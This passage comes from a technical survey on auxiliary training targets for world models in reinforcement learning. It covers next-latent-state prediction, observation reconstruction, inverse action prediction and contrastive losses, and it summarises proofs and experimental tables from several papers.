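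In the contrastive loss, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two latent states are, and the wrong candidates come from other moments in the data. The last column is about collapse, where the encoder stops distinguishing observations. A fully collapsed encoder gets a perfect score only under self-prediction, but an encoder trained with the other losses can still merge some states.

### Predicting the next latent state

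In the two-room example, if K and G have different latent states, self-prediction rules out the model that swaps them, because moving left must then lead to the latent state of K. It also rules out the false corridor, in which the agent jumps over a square. But if the encoder gives K and G the same latent state, the model can predict that state perfectly and the loss is zero, so self-prediction does not force the encoder to separate the rooms.

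Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, give the general result. An encoder whose latent states are enough to predict the expected reward and the probabilities of the next latent state satisfies bisimulation, the strictest of the merging rules described earlier. They also prove that correct optimal action values and latent transitions already determine the reward:

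$$r(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big]$$

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, identify two precautions against collapse. Training must treat the target $z_{t+1}$ as fixed, so that the encoder can't lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. The latent dynamics must also learn faster than the encoder. For linear networks, the paper proves that with both precautions the features keep their lengths and the angles between them throughout training, so different features can't become identical.

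Ni and colleagues tested the first precaution, treating the target as fixed during training, on simulated robots, using latent states of 50 numbers. Without it, the latent states came to vary in far fewer than 50 independent directions, and returns fell. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), which replaces DreamerV3's reconstruction loss with self-prediction, takes the second precaution by giving its predictors a higher learning rate.

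Tang and colleagues also describe what self-prediction keeps when the latent state is small. It favours eigenvectors of the transition matrix, which are features whose average value at the next step is a fixed multiple of their current value. The larger the multiple, ignoring its sign, the more the loss favours the feature. Random noise has a multiple of 0, so it is dropped first. The lamp that alternates between red and green is a bigger problem. A feature that is 1 for red and −1 for green has a multiple of −1, the largest size possible, so self-prediction favours the lamp as strongly as anything else in the environment.

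This result assumes a fixed policy, evenly distributed states and a symmetric transition matrix, and even then training can get stuck on other features. It also covers a version of the loss that ignores the action. Khetarpal, Guo and Avila Pires (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the version that includes actions, which they connect to action values instead of state values. The version with actions performed better overall in their experiments.

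### When the average latent state has the wrong value

In a random environment, a deterministic self-predicting model learns an average latent state, which can have the wrong value. Voelcker and colleagues point out that the value is guaranteed to be right only if it is affine in the latent features (a weighted sum of them plus a constant).

Suppose a drone flies towards a pole, and a gust pushes it to the left or right with equal chance. The latent state $z$ is its sideways position, −1 or 1, and the value is its distance from the pole, $|z|$. The drone is safe either way, so the true average value is 1. But the average position is 0, where the drone hits the pole and the value is 0. A planner that uses this average as its predicted state would choose to land for a reward of 0.5 instead of flying on.

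Adding a value-aware loss only partly solves the problem. When the two losses are weighted equally, their sum is lowest at a position of 0.5 or −0.5, where the value is 0.5, half the true value.

The encoder could avoid the conflict by adding the distance from the pole as a second feature. The average latent state would then be (0, 1), and the value function could compute the correct value of 1 from it. But no real state has a position of 0 and a distance of 1, so the model's next step would start from a combination it was never trained on. Voelcker and colleagues warn that an encoding with affine values can be hard to learn and may not give stable predictions.

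Using a stochastic model also helps. A bell curve fitted to −1 and 1 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its samples are on average about 0.80 from the pole. That is much closer to the true distance of 1, although the model still predicts some crashes. Training such a model on values from samples requires the calibrated loss described earlier.

Ni and colleagues found that the squared error worked well in environments with random distractors. Those experiments don't test the affine condition, because averaging the distractors was harmless when they had no effect on the reward.

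### Reconstructing the observation

If K and G look different, an encoder that allows exact reconstruction must give them different latent states. When the observation contains the whole state, this holds for every pair of different states, so the latent state keeps enough information to predict any reward, along with information about the lamp. However, a single image may not show speed, in which case training a decoder on single images doesn't force the latent state to include it.

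A model can rarely reconstruct camera images exactly. A small latent state can give a low average reconstruction error while omitting a small object, such as the ball in Pong.

An agent can imagine in latent space without producing images, so planning in imagination does not require a decoder. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) removes DreamerV3's decoder, predicts the encoding of the next observation, and still trains the policy on latent rollouts. With the same computing budget and model size, it outperformed DreamerV3 on four tasks from a set called Rooms, which is different from the Four Rooms grid. *TaskSense* (2026) argues instead that removing the decoder gives up the generative model that planning in imagination needs, so it filters the image before the encoder receives it.

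*When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) compares self-prediction with reconstruction in linear models with distractions. It finds that self-prediction is more helpful alongside value learning, while reconstruction can give more useful features by itself. The designer can also use both. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) reports that an agent trained with both losses beat versions missing one of them on three walking and trotting tasks, though these tasks were chosen as examples of that result.

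### Predicting the action

Inverse prediction gives the model two successive latent states and asks which action connects them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, prove that this penalises a merger that self-prediction misses. Suppose two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, lead from the same state to visibly different outcomes, and the data contain the first with probability $p$ and the second otherwise. If the encoder merges the outcomes, the model can predict the shared latent state perfectly after either action. But no action predictor can have an average squared error below

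$$\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\, \lVert a_1 - a_2 \rVert^2$$

where $m$ is the number of components in an action. The predictor receives the same input in both cases, so it can do no better than guess the average action.

In the two-room example, let left be −1 and right be 1, and suppose they are equally common. An encoder that merges K and G has a self-prediction loss of 0 and an inverse loss of at least 1. An encoder that separates them can bring both losses to 0.

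Shi and colleagues tested this with LeWM, the agent that learns only to predict its next latent state. For each task, they rendered the same recorded movements in either one colour scheme or many (36 for TwoRoom and 24 for the other tasks). A planner then searched for actions that would bring the predicted latent state close to that of a goal image. The table shows success rates.

| Task | One scheme, LeWM | One scheme, with inverse loss | Many schemes, LeWM | Many schemes, with inverse loss |
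|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a block) | 72.2% | 87.5% | 9.1% | 77.2% |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 88.5% | 91.1% | 53.2% | 97.3% |
| Cube | 60.9% | 71.1% | 60.7% | 75.4% |
| Reacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The benefit on Push-T came from changes to the encoder. Success fell from 75.5% to 21.1% when the team stopped the inverse loss from training the encoder, and to 9.4% when they shuffled the action labels. They did not check whether the original encoder merged the outcomes of different actions, so the proof remains only a likely explanation. LeWM also has no reward or value loss, and the gain could be smaller in an agent that has one.

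Inverse prediction can drop anything the agent does not affect. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a game where a paddle catches falling fruit. The researchers trained encoders on 50,000 random moves, froze them, and trained agents on the latent states. The encoder trained by inverse prediction recorded the fruit's position poorly, and its agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. They also prove that adding reward prediction isn't always enough, because two states can have the same immediate reward but need different actions.

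An encoder can also merge different places without increasing the loss. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) describes a ring of six states in which the agent always moves one step forward or back. An encoder that merges opposite states (1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 3 with 6) turns this into a ring of three. Two successive latent states still determine the action, so the loss is zero.

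A common remedy is to predict the first action from two states that are several steps apart. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) shows that this can fail at every distance if the dynamics are periodic, as they are in the ring, where the agent alternates between odd and even states whatever it does. The paper adds a self-prediction loss and proves that, with unlimited data, the encoder then keeps the part of the state that the agent controls, for a broad class of environments in which that part changes deterministically. The encoder may still merge opposite states in the ring, because the agent controls neither the alternation between odd and even states nor the lamp.

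*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) notes that such proofs assume a finite number of states, so they do not cover continuous control. The paper does not extend them to its own inverse-prediction method.

### Picking out the real next state

Contrastive training estimates how much information the current latent state and action give about the next latent state, and tries to increase it. Rakelly and colleagues prove that an encoder that maximizes this information keeps enough detail to represent the optimal action values for every reward function. In the two-room example, merging K and G would lose one bit of this information, because the action determines which room comes next.

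The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state, that the data cover every state and that training reaches the exact maximum. In practice, a contrastive loss uses a limited number of candidates. If each candidate comes from a game level with a different background, the background is enough to identify the right one, and the encoder can leave out the player.

The guarantee requires including the action. In a second version of the fruit game, the agent also had to open a gripper to catch the fruit. An encoder trained without actions lost track of whether the gripper was open, because the current state can't be used to predict what the agent will do with the gripper next. An encoder trained with actions did at least as well as learning from reward alone in both games.

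Negative examples also affect how the latent states are arranged. In a foraging task, *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023) found that training with them spread the latent states evenly, regardless of the environment's layout. Self-prediction captured the layout better and needed fewer training steps, but its advantage disappeared as the transitions became more random.

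### MuZero with three extra losses

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) added reconstruction, contrastive and self-prediction losses to MuZero, one at a time. They first tested the agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. Each agent trained for 30 million frames on a fixed number of levels per game and then played new ones. The scores are averages on a scale from about 0 to 1.

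| Training levels | MuZero | With reconstruction | With contrastive loss | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The extra losses hardly helped with 10 levels, but each gave a clear gain with 100 or more. The ranking of the three losses is less certain, because the results for 10 and 100 levels come from one run each, and the five reconstruction runs with 500 levels ranged from 0.54 to 0.75.

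The effect of self-prediction also varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. With 500 levels, it raised the score on Chaser from 0.24 to 0.89 but lowered it on Dodgeball from 0.77 to 0.41.

To find out what MuZero's latent states contained, Anand and colleagues trained a decoder on them without letting its training alter the states. In Chaser, the decoder could locate the player precisely in the current latent state but not in one predicted five steps ahead. The player's position matters for reward, so the model should have predicted it accurately. The team concludes that in varied environments, rewards may not be enough to learn even the dynamics that the task needs.

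They then tested transfer to new tasks in Meta-World, where a robot arm handles different objects. The agents trained on 10 or 45 tasks and then attempted new ones, before and after training on them for 10 million frames.

| Training tasks | Further training | MuZero | With reconstruction | With contrastive loss | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 26.5% | 25.0% | 17.0% | 17.8% |
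| 10 | 10 million frames | 94.1% | 97.5% | 60.0% | 51.3% |
| 45 | None | 17.7% | 18.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| 45 | 10 million frames | 76.7% | 81.7% | 77.3% | 77.2% |

The gains were much smaller here. Reconstruction added at most 5 percentage points, and the other two losses often hurt performance. Part of that harm arose before any transfer, as self-prediction lowered success on the 10 training tasks from 97.6% to 82.5%.

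Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak transfer. The data came from agents pursuing the training tasks, so the data covered little else. The reward and value losses may have biased the latent states towards features of the old tasks. The agents also had to discover the new reward, which they couldn't learn from a better model of the dynamics.

### Transfer to new rewards in later work

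Recent results support the explanation based on data. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent called MetaBFM on the same 45 Meta-World tasks, and the agent also failed on the five held-out tasks. But it adapted to a new reward for reaching a hidden target in all 50 environments when the targets were states it had visited while exploring.

Self-prediction also seems to transfer better when it covers more than one policy. *TD-JEPA* (2025) learns from recorded data without rewards to predict the long-term latent future under many policies, and can then produce a policy for a new reward without further training. It matched or beat the best existing methods across 13 datasets, and its advantage was clearest when the agent learned from camera images.

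Models that predict observations can transfer too. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) trained robot policies inside such a model on four groups of unfamiliar tasks, with another AI model judging success. The average success rate rose from 43.4% to 52.3%, although the gain ranged from 0.8 to 15.6 percentage points across the groups. After the team adapted the model with 500 real attempts at the new tasks, the rate reached 66.0%.

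None of these three results includes a value-only model trained on the same data, so they can't show how much of the transfer comes from the prediction target.

### What the extra detail costs

A model that keeps more of the environment needs more capacity. *Segment to Focus* (2026) illustrates this with a video model trained on scenes with moving backgrounds. When the loss covered the whole image, the model accurately reproduced the background video and even the camera shake. Restricting the loss to the agent's pixels kept the agent sharp but blurred the rest. However, someone has to specify which pixels matter, and a new task may need different ones.

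Rakelly and colleagues suspect that this drawback is unavoidable. They conjecture that any encoding sufficient for every policy must contain at least as much information as the smallest encoding that maximises contrastive information.

Extra targets can also slow learning, depending on the task. Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the observations of simulated robots. As the number of distractors grew, the performance of agents that predicted observations fell much faster than that of agents that predicted latent states. In 20 grid tasks with clean observations and a reward only at the end, agents that predicted observations did better than agents that predicted latent states, and both did better than an agent without an extra target. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise found that self-prediction was crucial in some environments and harmful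 in others. It suggests that self-prediction helps when the reward carries little information.

A detailed latent state does not guarantee accurate dynamics, as DreamerV3's rollout errors show. On Push-T, Shi and colleagues' inverse loss raised the rank correlation between the predicted and real costs of plans, but only from about 0.16 to 0.40. With colour schemes the model had never seen, the loss raised the success rate from 4.2% to only 13.4%.

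Predicting more detail also can't make up for actions missing from the data. Kim points out that a model trained only to predict what happened may learn correlations instead of the effects of actions. If a recorded driver always brakes at red lights, the model may predict that the car stops there even when the planner chooses to accelerate.

The table below compares the targets and gives the basis for each entry. It leaves out changes in dynamics and starting states, because none of these experiments isolated them.

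| Added to reward and value | What the model keeps | What it can still lose | Task changes it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Correct values for the training reward (proof) | Irrelevant variables, differences between states of equal value, and real transitions (proof) | New rewards whose value functions the model already averages correctly (proof) |
| Next latent state | Transitions between latent states in deterministic environments (proof) | Differences between states with the same rewards and the same latent future (proof) | New Procgen levels (experiment); new rewards, after training on many policies without rewards (experiment) |
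| Observation | Everything visible, if reconstruction is exact (proof) | Small objects (experiment); anything a single image doesn't show (argument) | New Procgen levels (experiment); new rewards for anything visible (argument) |
| Action | Differences between the outcomes of different actions (proof) | Anything the agent doesn't affect (proof and experiment) | Variation among familiar colour schemes, but rarely new ones (experiment) |
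| Real next state among candidates | Enough for any reward that depends on the state, with full data and an exact fit (proof) | Random noise, and details not needed to pick the right candidate (argument) | New Procgen levels (experiment); new rewards under the same ideal conditions (proof), but with no gain in Meta-World without further training (experiment) |
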